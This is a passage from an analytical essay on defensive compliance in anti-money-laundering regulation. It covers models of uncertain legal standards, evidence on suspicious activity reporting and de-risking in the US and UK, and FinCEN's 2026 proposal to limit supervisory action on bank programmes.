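The bank in Takáts's model faces a known fine for a clear failure. In due diligence, a bank often doesn't know what would count as a failure, and it chooses how much to do rather than simply yes or no. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, studied this kind of choice for legal standards in general, such as "reasonable care". Extra care costs money, but it lowers the chance that a court will hold the firm liable.

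Suppose a bank must decide how many checks to run on a customer. It does the cheapest first, so the first check costs $15, the second $30, the third $45 and so on. Ten is the right number, given the bank's costs and the public benefit. If an examiner thinks the bank has done too few, the bank pays a $1,900 penalty.

| Number the examiner may require | Number the bank chooses | Cost of the checks | Expected penalty | Total |
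|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 10 | $825 | $0 | $825 |
| 9, 10 or 11, equally likely | 11 | $990 | $0 | $990 |
| Anything from 1 to 19, equally likely | 6 | $315 | $1,300 | $1,615 |

When the examiner may require 9, 10 or 11 checks, the eleventh check costs $165 and removes a one-in-three chance of the penalty, which is worth $633 to the bank, so the bank runs it as a precaution. When the examiner may require anything from 1 to 19 checks, each extra check lowers the chance of the penalty by only one in 19, which is worth $100. The sixth check costs $90 and the seventh $105, so the bank stops at six and accepts that it will probably fail.

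The examiner's requirement averages ten in every row, so she is as likely to ask for too little as for too much. Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, the working paper with the mathematics, that such errors generally don't cancel out, because the firm gains nothing when it exceeds the standard but pays the whole penalty when it falls just short.

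In the main version of their model, a firm chooses how much risk to create, and if a court holds it liable it pays for all the harm. At the socially best level of risk, let *L* be the expected harm and *F* the chance of liability, and let *L*′ and *F*′ be the amounts by which these grow with a little more risk. The firm is too careful if

*F*′*L* > (1 − *F*)*L*′.

The left side is what the firm saves by making liability less likely. The right side is the part of the extra harm for which it expects to avoid liability. When the firm knows roughly where the standard lies, a small change in its conduct changes the chance of liability a lot, so *F*′ is large and the firm tends to overcomply. When the standard could be almost anywhere, *F*′ is small and the firm tends to do too little.

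The authorities can correct either error by changing the penalty or the standard. Raising the penalty from $1,900 to $2,900 would move the bank in the last row of the table from six checks to ten, but the bank in the middle row would still choose eleven. For that bank, the supervisor could aim for nine checks instead of ten. Examiners would then ask for eight, nine or ten, and the bank would do ten. But a supervisor can only choose the right correction if it knows how uncertain banks are.

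The pressure to do too much also depends on whether the penalty jumps from nothing to a large sum as soon as a firm falls short. *Legal Error*, an encyclopedia entry by Schwartz (1998), describes an objection from the legal scholars Kahan and Grady, who assume that a firm pays only for the harm that the missing care would have prevented. Kahan's example is a fence around a cricket ground. If ten feet is the right height but courts wrongly demand eleven, the owner of a ten-foot fence pays only for damage from balls that fly between ten and eleven feet high. That damage costs less than an extra foot of fence, so he leaves the fence at ten feet.

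Penalties on banks seldom work like Kahan's fence example. De Nederlandsche Bank's 2025 fine on bunq, for example, didn't depend on any crime that better checks would have stopped. Schwartz concludes that a rule with a jump like this generally leads to too much care rather than too little, unless decision-makers' views vary very widely. He also warns that there is hardly any evidence on how often such errors occur or how they affect behaviour.

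Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, later tested the question in a laboratory by varying how unpredictable the standard was. They reported a U-shaped result, so more uncertainty didn't push people steadily in one direction. Participants chose a position on a sliding scale that showed them the payoffs. Bank staff aren't shown the payoffs, and they may not even agree on the range of standards an examiner might apply.

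### Staff and examiners protect themselves too

The example so far treats the bank as a single person, but its employees may have different incentives. Suppose the government follows Takáts's advice and cuts the penalty for not reporting the florist from $50 million to $1 million. The expected cost of not reporting him falls to $10, so the bank would now rather save the $150 that a report costs. But the employee reviewing the alert doesn't pay the $150. If she closes the alert and the florist turns out to be a criminal, her name is on the file, whereas if she reports him, probably nobody will ask her why. So she may well keep filing reports that her employer would prefer not to pay for.

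Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described this behaviour in a lecture, *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004). He distinguished primary risk, the harm an organisation is supposed to prevent, from secondary risk, the damage to the organisation or its staff if they get the blame. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is a lawsuit or a ruined reputation. Power argued that companies, professions and government bodies were spending more of their effort on secondary risk. One of his examples was Britain's new money-laundering rules, which the press expected to produce a wave of "defensive" reports from accountants and lawyers.

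He also gave the example of student references, which universities had made so bland that employers were hiring consultants to look into applicants instead. The references lost their value much as the reports do in Takáts's model, though no government fine was involved.

Power also explains how checklists can replace judgement. Organisations want a record that shows who decided what and whether they followed the procedure. In the florist's case, an employee might write, "I know this trade, and these deposits are normal in May." That note is useful, but someone may later say she was wrong. A ticked box marked "source of funds reviewed" is harder to criticise, and easier for her manager to count and for an examiner to test. After a scandal the bank can add another box, but somebody has to take responsibility for removing one. Over time, the employee may spend more of her day filling in the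 form than examining the deposits.

Each person in this account is behaving sensibly, so it is hard for any of them to stop. Power doubted that a change in auditors' liability would change much on its own, because defensive habits had become part of how organisations work. If the same is true of banks, lower fines would reduce overreporting slowly at best. Power wanted the public to accept that a reasonable judgement can turn out to be wrong, and he wanted organisations to create internal settings free of blame.

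Power argues from observation in his lecture and does not measure how much time staff spend protecting themselves. Fear of blame can also be useful. An employee who knew that nobody would ever check her files might close every alert without investigating it, and Power accepts that outside pressure helps maintain the quality of professional work.

Examiners have similar reasons to be cautious. If an examiner accepts a thin file on a customer and a drug cartel later turns out to have used the bank, legislators may ask why she missed it. She seldom gets into trouble for asking a bank to do too much. The bank pays for the extra checks, and the florist who loses his account is unlikely to find out that she was involved, so he can't complain about her. Her superiors also have to worry about FATF's assessors. Some examiners are lenient with banks all the same, especially large ones with political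 friends.

Regulators try to protect themselves by saying they can't prevent every failure. Power saw this partly as a way for them to manage their reputations, and he doubted it would work once a failure had hurt people. A regulator might regard the near-collapse of the insurer Equitable Life as statistically tolerable, but its policyholders did not. FATF's rejection of "zero failure" is open to the same doubt, because people accept it most easily before anything has gone wrong.

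Caution can also compound. Suppose lawmakers want ten checks on a customer, and the supervisor, the bank's managers and the employee each add 20% to be safe. The customer then faces about 17 checks (10 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2), although nobody thinks 17 is the right number.

### What the argument depends on

The employee's decision to report the florist depends on the chance of a penalty, which nobody can measure. If that chance is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, staying silent has an expected cost of $50 and she shouldn't file, but no employee can tell those two probabilities apart. The calculation explains why a bank might report innocent people, but it doesn't prove that any particular report was excessive.

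It also assumes that a report protects the bank completely. In practice, a bank that reports the florist three times and keeps his account has created evidence that it suspected him and continued to serve him. It may therefore close the account as well as report him.

Takáts's result depends heavily on the assumption that a report can't convey how suspicious the bank is of a transaction. Real reports, however, describe what happened. If investigators can use that description to sort the strong reports from the weak, the extra reports will waste some of their time without keeping them from finding the useful ones. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. This is some evidence against the simplest version of Takáts's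 argument.

By this argument, small firms have less reason to do too much. A money-transfer shop with $200,000 in assets can't lose $50 million. If the worst that can happen is bankruptcy, a 1 in 100,000 chance of it costs the owners about $2, far less than the $150 for a report. Large fines therefore put the most pressure on large firms, which often have the best controls already, and little on a shop that could close and reopen under another name.

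Some small firms may decide whether to have a compliance programme at all, rather than how good to make it. Schwartz describes models of this choice in which firms have less reason to comply when the authorities penalise some firms that comply or miss some that don't. If the authorities penalise 60% of firms without a programme and 20% of firms with a good one, a good programme lowers a firm's chance of a penalty by only 40 percentage points. With perfect enforcement, it would lower that chance by 100 points.

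A firm that is far below the standard may also see no point in small improvements. If the examiner will require 9, 10 or 11 checks, a bank that does 3 gains nothing from a fourth, because its chance of a penalty doesn't fall until it does at least 9.

The same bank will probably do too much where examiners look, such as the notes in a customer's file, and too little where they rarely look or where improvements are expensive. Managers may also have to answer for this year's budget long before they answer for a penalty, which would help explain why TD Bank left most of its transactions unmonitored even though it was a large firm with a great deal to lose. The number of reports and the length of the files are therefore poor guides to whether a bank is careful enough.

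### When vagueness helps

Some vagueness is deliberate. Takáts notes that American authorities left "suspicion" undefined so that launderers could not avoid being reported by following simple rules, and so that banks would have to keep learning how laundering works instead of doing the minimum a precise definition required.

A vague standard can also discourage banks from doing only the bare minimum when a rule can't capture everything they ought to do. Suppose lawmakers can describe only six of ten useful checks precisely enough to put them in a rule. A bank would do six checks under that rule, but eleven, to be safe, under a vague standard that examiners might interpret as nine, ten or eleven. One check too many is probably better than four too few, at least for a risky customer, though six may already be more than enough for a pensioner with a savings account.

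This only works if the range is narrow. With a range from 1 to 19, the bank does six checks again, so the vague standard gains nothing over the written rule. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, argues that a steady, moderate level of legal uncertainty is likely to be better than large swings between certainty and uncertainty. By contrast, the law review article *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that less uncertainty tends to make firms take more compliant positions. Both can be right, since narrowing a very wide range will usually raise compliance, while removing the last of the doubt may lower it slightly.

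Firms usually have reasons to dislike a vague standard, even when it makes them behave better. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov found that an unclear standard leaves a firm worse off if the authorities concentrate on the worst violations or punish them more heavily. The firm suffers more if it turns out to be far below the standard, but gets no reward for being far above it. They also found that a firm benefits from uncertainty when it needs advance approval from a cautious regulator. A vaguer standard makes it more likely that the regulator will decide the law requires very little and grant approval. If the regulator decides the law requires more than the firm has offered, it refuses, and the firm is no worse off for falling far short than for narrowly missing.

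Baker and Raskolnikov add that large companies will even accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear. The bank in the last row of the table would do the same. It carries out only six checks, but its total expected cost is $1,615. A clear rule requiring 14 checks would cost it $1,575.

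## How much defensive compliance is there, and does supervision cause it?

A bank that fears its supervisor has a motive to report innocent customers, close their accounts, and run full checks on low-risk customers who need only light ones. Some banks admit to filing reports and refusing customers for this reason. It is much harder to find out how many banks do so, and how often, because a defensive report looks like a sincere one and a bank seldom has to tell anyone why it dropped a customer.

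### How many reports firms file

| Country | Latest annual count | Earlier count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.8 million (fiscal 2025) | 4.3 million (fiscal 2022) | Suspicious activity reports |
| United Kingdom | 866,616 (year to March 2025) | 463,938 (year to March 2018) | Suspicious activity reports |
| Netherlands | Just over 3 million (2025) | About 3.5 million (2024) | Reports of "unusual" transactions |

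The American figures come from *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit. The latest British figure, from the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), is 87% higher than the figure seven years earlier.

That is one report a year for roughly every 70 Americans, every 80 Britons and every 6 Dutch people. Fear among Dutch firms probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a fixed rule decides what is unusual for some of the transactions they report. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) distinguishes "objective" reports, which such rules require, from "subjective" ones, which depend on the firm's judgement. The Dutch total fell by almost half a million in 2025, largely because reports on credit-card transactions dropped back after an exceptional year. The financial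 intelligence unit itself declared 92,043 transactions suspicious in 2025.

Fixed rules also add to the American total of reports. Banks that served state-licensed cannabis businesses had to file reports on them because federal law banned the trade. According to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), the banks flagged no suspicious activity in about 80% of those reports.

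The number of reports may rise because firms have become more nervous, there is more fraud, software finds more of it, or more firms have to report.

### Reports without a suspicion

Reading the reports is a better way to find defensive ones. The Law Commission's *Anti-money laundering* (2019) contains the first independent review of this kind in Britain. The Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, looked mainly at consent requests. A firm files one when it suspects it is about to handle criminal property. If the financial intelligence unit consents, the firm has a defence against a money-laundering charge. The transaction has to wait for the unit's decision, which can take seven working days, or over a month longer if the unit refuses at first.

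The reviewers read all 563 consent requests from five days, one for each weekday. They checked whether the firm had described a suspicion in the legal sense, which requires only a possibility that is "more than fanciful". In 81 requests (14%), it had not. The daily share ranged from 11% to 22%. The reviewers also read 100 ordinary reports, which the unit had picked at random, and found no suspicion in 13.

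If the 13% rate still held in 2024-25, British firms filed about 105,000 ordinary reports that year without a legal suspicion. But the rate comes from a sample of 100, which is consistent with anything from about 57,000 to 170,000 such reports, even if nothing has changed since the review.

Some of the requests were plainly excessive. One bank asked for consent to a payment of less than £100 to an ordinary shop in Amsterdam because the customer might buy something lawful that a drug user could also use. The bank froze the account until it got an answer. At a large bank, an investigator closed an automated alert as harmless, and a colleague then reported the customer without adding a reason. A third firm reported a British professional from an ethnic minority who was buying a property with money from their parents' country. The firm had documents on the source of the money, but it filed the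 report out of caution because it had never handled a transfer from that country.

Only the property case has a stated motive. The bank that worried about the Amsterdam shop may have feared its supervisor or misunderstood the law. The Commission found a lot of misunderstanding, so part of the 13% or 14% isn't defensive.

The figure also leaves out defensive reports that pass the legal test. "More than fanciful" is a low threshold, and the bank's report on the florist might well meet it, even though the employee was almost sure the florist was honest. Reports can also be useless without being defensive. The law firm Dickson Minto told the Commission that almost all the reports it was legally required to make concerned matters it thought were of no general use to the authorities. The reviewers could not ask police officers which reports had helped them, so the review doesn't measure usefulness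 either.

British firms may also be reporting too little. In its 2018 evaluation of the UK, FATF criticised the poor quality of many reports and the low number from many sectors outside banking.

### What a low follow-up rate proves

For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association of large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members on how often investigators contacted them about a report. These banks had filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, the median share of these reports that led to an inquiry was 4%. For currency transaction reports, the average was 0.44%.

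Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the 4% is not a full measure of usefulness, though people who share the Institute's preference for lighter rules often treat it as one. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its database in fiscal 2025. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) and found that more than 72% had used banks' reports in investigations.

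US tax investigators found at least one filing, such as a suspicious activity report or a cash report, on the main suspect in 88.6% of the criminal cases they opened in fiscal 2025. 11.7% of their cases began with a filing. In Britain, suspicious activity reports helped the authorities deny criminals £230.4 million in the year ending 2023, according to the UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report*. That was 36% of all the assets they denied.

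These figures show that reports help in many investigations, but not that a large share of reports are useful. FinCEN's summary also gives counts for five FBI programmes, including financial crime, drugs and terrorism. Those counts add up to about 20,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 in which people under investigation appeared, or 0.4% of the year's total. Other agencies also use the reports, and investigators may identify a suspect years later from a report that nobody needs today. Still, most reports probably never contribute to a case.

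Even if investigators follow up only 4% of reports, banks may have filed them out of sincere suspicion rather than defensively. Launderers are so rare that most customers a bank suspects will be innocent, and investigators with limited time would follow up few of the reports.

The survey also contains some evidence against the worst case in Takáts's model, in which banks report everything. The nineteen banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about one report for every 25 alerts. Some reports cover several alerts, and monitoring software raises many baseless ones, but the banks were clearly still choosing which alerts to report.

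The most direct evidence about motive comes from interviews. Representatives of some American banks told GAO that they had filed reports on activity they did not think was suspicious, to avoid possible criticism from examiners. They had little reason to invent this, since it reflects badly on them. But GAO didn't say how many banks or reports were involved.

### Accounts near the Mexican border

Businesses near the US border with Mexico handle a lot of cash and receive many payments from abroad, for both legal and criminal reasons. After complaints that banks were leaving the area, GAO sent a questionnaire to 406 banks nationwide, including all 115 that operated near the border (*Bank Secrecy Act*, 2018). The weighted response rate was 46.5%, so the banks that cared most about the subject may be overrepresented.

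About 80% of border banks closed at least one account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. Most of those reasons sound legitimate. Of the banks that closed accounts, 93% said they had filed suspicious activity reports on some of the customers, and 80% said some customers had not answered their questions properly.

Defensive reports may explain some of the link between account closures and reports. Three of the 19 border banks that GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, which ranged from one to four. If a bank with a limit of one filed a defensive report on the florist, it would close his account and record the reason as suspicious activity.

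GAO also asked banks why they refused or limited accounts for certain high-risk businesses, such as money-transfer companies and foreign firms. Banks could give more than one reason.

| Reason for refusing or limiting accounts | Border banks | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| The type of business was outside the bank's risk tolerance | 88% | 82% |
| It drew heavier supervision | 80% | 74% |
| The bank could not manage the risk, for example for lack of staff | 69% | 77% |

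The second row is the best available measure of how common supervisory pressure is. The share among border banks is high, at 80%, though with sampling error it could be anywhere from 69% to 89%. Supervision did not necessarily cause 80% of the refusals, because a bank that ticked all three reasons might have refused the customer for any one of them. "Risk tolerance" is also ambiguous, since a bank may have a low tolerance for money laundering or for disputes with its examiner.

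In the interviews, one bank said it had stopped serving money-transfer companies because it wanted its regulator to think well of it, and because such customers brought high risk and little profit. A second felt pressure to close accounts because of examiners' particular concerns rather than its own risk assessment. A third had stopped serving wholesalers who sold used clothes to Mexican buyers for cash, because it could not tell where the money came from. The clothing case looks like ordinary risk management, at least if the bank had really tried to find out. In the money-transfer case, supervision and low profit both played a part, and GAO had no way to separate their effects.

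Fewer accounts were closed than the percentages suggest. Among banks that gave figures for 2016, one very large bank accounted for 4,402 of the 5,396 closures of personal accounts near the border. Two very large banks accounted for most closures overall, but they closed less than half a percent of their accounts. Outside the border region, 26% of small banks had closed an account because of money-laundering risk, compared with 95% of large ones. This fits the theory that large firms feel more pressure, but a bank with more customers is also more likely to have had at least one it needed to drop.

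The effects could be serious for customers who did lose an account. A produce trader told GAO that she needed almost seven months to open another.

GAO used statistical models to estimate how likely counties were to lose bank branches. A county with 200 suspicious activity reports per billion dollars of deposits was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose a branch in the following year than a county with none, after allowing for differences in age, income and other factors. The most urban counties were 22 points more likely to lose one than the most rural. A high number of reports may reflect heavy compliance work or a lot of crime, and GAO accepted that it could not determine from its models which of the two drove branches away. Six of ten border banks that discussed their branch closures said compliance had played no part.

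In 2021, FATF began a review of existing knowledge about unintended consequences. It attributed de-risking to a mixture of causes, including low profits, worries about reputation and the burden of regulation. That agrees with GAO's interviews, but FATF didn't measure how much each cause contributed.

### Lighter checks that banks don't use

There is almost no record of how often banks run their full procedure when the law would have let them do less. Authorities count reports, and surveys can cover closed accounts, but nobody records when a pensioner has to show three documents and one would have been enough. FATF's 2025 revision shows that FATF thought banks used simplified due diligence too little, but it gives little information about how common the problem is or why it occurs.

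A bank may run full checks on a low-risk customer because it worries that an examiner will dispute the low rating. It may also do so because proving low risk costs more than the checks it would save, or because two procedures need more training and software than one. A survey asking banks to choose between these reasons would probably overstate the first, since it is more comfortable for a compliance officer to blame the regulator than to admit that the bank's computer system can't handle a second procedure.

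Examiners find fault often enough to make the worry reasonable. GAO reported that American regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violating the anti-money-laundering law each year from fiscal 2015 to 2018, though few of the violations concerned weaknesses in a bank's whole compliance programme. The figure doesn't show how many banks were cited for using a simplification the law allowed, which a bank would need to know.

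Britain's consent requests offer a rough comparison with simplified due diligence. At the time of the Law Commission's review, the law already let banks carry out some transactions of up to £250 on a suspect account without asking for consent. The bank that was worried about the shop in Amsterdam asked anyway, over less than £100. In 2023 the government raised the limit to £1,000, and the number of requests fell, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024*. Many banks evidently will use a permission to do less when it sets a fixed limit, but simplified due diligence depends on a judgement about risk, which an examiner can dispute later.

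### Is supervision the cause?

The best causal evidence is the Italian study by Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, in which inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Some banks had probably been reporting too little, which inspections are meant to correct. So although the study is strong evidence that supervision increases reporting, it is rather weak evidence that supervision causes defensive reporting.

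A large penalty might frighten other banks too. Several border banks told GAO that they had become more cautious after the 2012 action against HSBC, which cost that bank more than $1.9 billion. One said that many of its neighbours had stopped serving cross-border businesses after the case. They may be right about the effect of the penalty, but they were explaining their decisions several years later, and there was no comparison group of banks that hadn't heard about HSBC.

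TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024, ten days into the American fiscal year, so nearly all of fiscal 2025 came after the plea. Suspicious activity reports from all firms rose from 4.7 million in fiscal 2024 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, about the same increase as the year before, so FinCEN's figures show no sign of panic. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), an article by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars that also cites FinCEN, gives a rise of 8% for the calendar year, to 4.1 million. The different dates can't easily explain a gap of 700,000 reports, and someone who wanted to find an effect could pick the second series. Neither series shows what would have happened without the plea.

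The effect of reassuring banks is also hard to measure. FATF announced in October 2014 that it did not expect "zero failure", and GAO's survey covered the next two years. Banks still gave heavier supervision as one of their main reasons for refusing customers, so the announcement didn't solve the problem. It may have made the problem smaller, but we can't tell without a similar survey from before 2014.

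The effect of supervision is hard to separate from that of fines, which are sometimes offered as a rival explanation, because a fine often begins with an examiner's finding. But an ordinary bank is far more likely to get a citation from an examiner than a ruinous penalty. FinCEN issued three civil penalties in fiscal 2025, when about 335,000 institutions and other filers sent it reports, though other authorities also impose fines. Banks mentioned both concerns in the GAO interviews. One bank stayed out of a border town because a penalty there could have shut down the whole bank, while the bank that dropped its money-transfer customers just wanted to be on good terms with its regulator.

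There is better evidence that criminal liability is a separate cause, at least in Britain. An employee there can commit a crime by failing to report a suspicion, or by missing one that she had reasonable grounds to form. The Law Commission found that this personal risk led to defensive reporting, as did fear of criticism from regulators. The 2023 change helps test this because it narrowed the criminal offence and left supervisors' powers alone. According to the National Crime Agency, consent requests fell, with no marked effect on the value of assets denied to criminals. Criminal liability had therefore probably been producing many requests of little value. The test is limited because a bank that no longer needs consent must still report its suspicion, and because other things changed in the same period. Personal liability can't be the only cause either, since American firms file slightly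 more reports per head of population than British firms, although criminal charges in America generally require a wilful breach.

Low profit explains some refusals, but supervision can be one cause of the low profit. Suppose a money-transfer company brings a bank $5,000 a year and costs it $6,000 in monitoring. The bank can truthfully say that it closed the account because it lost money. Supervision caused the closure if $3,000 of the monitoring was there only to satisfy an examiner, but not if the bank would have wanted all $6,000 of it anyway. In a 2015 speech that GAO cites, a senior Treasury official said that banks were closing accounts more because serving those customers had become too expensive than because they couldn't manage the risk. He said that uncertainty about what supervisors expected was one reason for the expense.

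Pressure from foreign correspondent banks matters more in small countries than on the Mexican border. A correspondent bank makes payments for other banks, and a bank in a small economy may depend on one in New York for all its dollar transfers. If the New York bank objects to money-transfer companies, the smaller bank may have to drop them even if its own supervisor doesn't object to them. The local supervisor can tell banks that they may keep these customers, but can't promise that examiners in New York will agree. American banks can make dollar payments at home, so this pressure explains little of what GAO found.

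## Can the standard be made clearer without making it easy to game?

A regulator could tell banks exactly how much checking is enough. It might say, for example, that a bank need not look at any transfer below $5,000 on a pensioner's account. Banks would welcome the clarity, but a fraudster who knew the rule could use a pensioner's account to move money in smaller transfers that the bank would not have to check.

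A regulator can also leave the amount of checking open and specify when a supervisor may punish a bank for its choice. Launderers learn much less from such a rule. The US financial intelligence unit, FinCEN (2026), took this approach in April 2026, when it proposed rewriting the rule that requires banks and ten other kinds of firm to run an anti-money-laundering programme (their policies, controls, testing and training). FinCEN cited Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint that supervision too often had a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation".

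The rule is not yet law. Three bank regulators issued a matching proposal at the same time as FinCEN, according to Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026). Comments on FinCEN's version closed on 9 June, according to a tracker by the accounting firm BDO, and the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. On 26 October, the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026), still described all of these as proposals. FinCEN plans for its final rule to take effect 12 months after it is issued, so even a rule issued in December 2026 would not take effect until December 2027.

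### Designing a programme and carrying it out

The proposal would require a bank to establish a programme and then maintain it. To establish one, the bank would have to design policies and controls that fit its own assessment of risk, arrange independent tests, appoint a responsible officer in the United States, and train its staff. To maintain the programme, the bank would have to implement it "in all material respects".

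The split limits punishment when a bank carries out a good design badly. FinCEN and the bank regulators could then take significant action only if the failure is "significant or systemic". An examiner who found three files without proof of ownership, all handled by one new employee, could still point them out but couldn't start a major action over them. If the design itself is bad, supervisors can act much as they do now.

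American examiners already distinguish isolated violations from systemic ones, and according to Subject to Inquiry, many core elements of the proposal restate longstanding requirements and expectations. But the proposal would turn that distinction, which is now in an examiners' manual, into a legal limit on what supervisors may do.

The limit is only as clear as the word "material", which, as Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) points out, the proposal doesn't define. FinCEN gives three examples of material failures instead:

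- Staff don't carry out the bank's procedures consistently or on time because the bank no longer has enough resources for them.
- Gaps in the risk assessment leave higher risks uncovered, as when monitoring software misses large volumes or whole types of transactions.
- Weaknesses in the assessment, including bad data, seriously weaken the bank's controls.

TD Bank's unmonitored payments would fit the second example. The examples help much less with a bank that monitors 95% of its transactions and has a two-week backlog of alerts. FinCEN asked the public whether banks need more explanation of what counts as a significant or systemic failure, which suggests it saw the problem.

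A bank must also update its risk assessment promptly when it knows, or has reason to know, that its risks have changed significantly. If it starts to offer instant payments and never assesses them, it may no longer have a properly established programme, in which case the limit on punishment would no longer apply. FinCEN included this rule partly to prevent what it calls "paper programs", which appear to meet the requirements but achieve nothing.

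It also gives a determined supervisor a way round the limit. Suppose staff close alerts without reading them because there are too many. That seems to be a failure to carry out the programme, but the supervisor could argue that a reasonable design would have provided more staff. The supervisor could redescribe many failures of execution as failures of design, and FinCEN offers no test for telling them apart when they overlap.

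### Whose judgement counts

FinCEN thinks firms know their own customers and risks better than the government does, so it doesn't want examiners to replace a bank's reasonable judgement with their own. Examiners would still check whether the bank's decisions about staff and money follow from a reasonably designed risk assessment, and whether the bank knows, or should know, of a shortage that could make the programme fail.

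Bank A gave country risk a weight of 20% when it rated the car exporter. An examiner who would have chosen 40% could not object for that reason alone. She would have to argue that 20% was unreasonable, which is harder. FinCEN prescribes no method for assessing risk and accepts that a small local bank may rely on what its staff know about nearby businesses. An employee who knows that florists take in a lot of cash in the week of Mother's Day could then use that knowledge with less fear that an examiner will ask for a more scientific method.

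Firms had asked for much of this. FinCEN received 86 comments on an earlier version of the rule, which it published in July 2024 and has now withdrawn. That version would have required a bank to distribute its resources in a way that "takes into account" higher-risk and lower-risk customers. No commenter supported that wording. Critics feared that examiners could still penalise a bank for moving staff away from low-risk customers. They asked FinCEN to use the language of a 2020 statute, under which more attention should go to higher-risk customers "rather than" to lower-risk ones, and FinCEN has done so. Several commenters also wanted FinCEN to say clearly that a programme need not be perfect to be effective, and it now accepts that a programme can be effective without preventing every minor misuse.

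Other commenters had complained that the 2024 version would add costs, especially for small firms, without improving programmes. FinCEN expects the new version to leave total spending across all firms unchanged. It estimates that a bank or credit union spends about $600,000 a year on its programme, as an average weighted by size. Banks would spend the same money on riskier customers and, FinCEN hopes, catch more criminals. FinCEN admits that it lacks reliable figures on current costs, so it may be hard to tell later whether this happened.

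### A pensioner's account

An invented case shows what might change. A bank rates 20,000 of its customers, all pensioners, as low-risk, and its software flags any transfer of more than $2,000 into or out of their accounts. This produces 6,000 alerts a year, and each takes 20 minutes to review. The bank checks 500 past alerts and finds that none led to a suspicious activity report. It raises the threshold to $10,000, which cuts the alerts to 600 a year and saves 1,800 hours. It uses that time to review money-transfer companies.

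The next year, a fraudster persuades a 78-year-old widower to pass on money for him. Fifteen transfers of $4,000 each from other victims go through the widower's account. The new threshold flags none of them, though the old one would have flagged them all.

The bank's evidence was decent but limited. If a random sample of 500 alerts contains no useful ones, the true share could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 36 useful alerts a year. The bank accepted that some useful alerts might exist and decided that its staff could do more good elsewhere, which is the kind of choice a risk-based approach requires.

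Under present practice, if a bank's process is sound, the examiner is supposed to object to an individual decision only when it affects the adequacy of the programme. She can easily say that this decision does, since the software missed fifteen identical transfers in a row. One bad account among 20,000 is unlikely to lead to a fine. More likely, she will criticise the new threshold in her report and the bank will restore the old one for all 20,000 customers, because it would rather spend 1,800 hours on pointless reviews than argue with its regulator.

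Under the proposal, the examiner would first look at the design. Banks would have to review a list of national priorities, and the current list, from 2021, includes fraud. FinCEN has also published an analysis of the financial exploitation of elderly people. A bank that considered whether pensioners launder money, but not whether criminals might use them, would have trouble calling its assessment reasonable. If it considered both, and perhaps kept a separate alert for sudden changes in how a customer uses an account, the design would probably pass. Because the bank also followed its design faithfully, the examiner could then suggest a lower threshold but would have little basis for a significant action.

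The outcome depends heavily on details that the fraud itself doesn't reveal:

| What the examiner finds | Likely result now | Likely result under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The bank considered fraud involving the elderly, tested old alerts and moved the hours to riskier customers | Criticism, and pressure to restore the old threshold | A suggestion at most |
| The risk assessment never mentions such fraud | Criticism, and an order to redo the assessment | Possibly a failure of design, with no limit on the response |
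| The bank's own tests had found five similar cases, and it changed nothing | Formal action is possible | Formal action is possible |
| The bank dismissed the reviewers instead of moving them, though its programme promised to move them | Criticism, if the examiner notices | Possibly a material failure, because the bank isn't using its resources as planned |

The proposal makes a real difference to the careful bank in the first row but little to the others. Even the careful bank isn't completely safe, because the limit covers only actions based on the programme rule and doesn't affect criminal liability. If an employee had noticed the fifteen transfers and had reason to suspect a crime, failing to report them could still breach a separate duty.

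To end up in the first row, the bank also has to show that it considered the risk, tested the alerts and moved the staff. It can stop reviewing harmless transfers, but it will probably write a longer memo explaining why.

### Thirty days' notice

A bank regulator would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice and share the evidence before taking a significant supervisory action under authority that FinCEN has delegated to it. The regulator could shorten that period if the bank's condition required a quicker response. It would have to consider FinCEN's opinion but would not have to follow it. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Regulations With Bank Regulators Making Coordinated Proposals*, bank regulators have never had such a duty. They can also act under their own statutes, and FinCEN expects them to accept a similar duty to consult when they do.

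Consultation could make treatment more consistent, because FinCEN would see cases from every regulator. Examiners seldom have evidence of what a bank's reports achieved, but FinCEN holds those reports and deals with the agencies that use them, so it may know that a bank with untidy files sent the tip that started an important investigation. When FinCEN reviewed a proposed action, its director would consider how far the bank had given investigators highly useful information.

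But the director would also give credit for innovative work with "demonstrable outputs", such as effective use of artificial intelligence. That may encourage some banks to buy impressive software mainly to have something to show. A savings bank for pensioners could look unhelpful because it rarely sees anything worth reporting, although FinCEN says it would take a bank's low-risk business into account.

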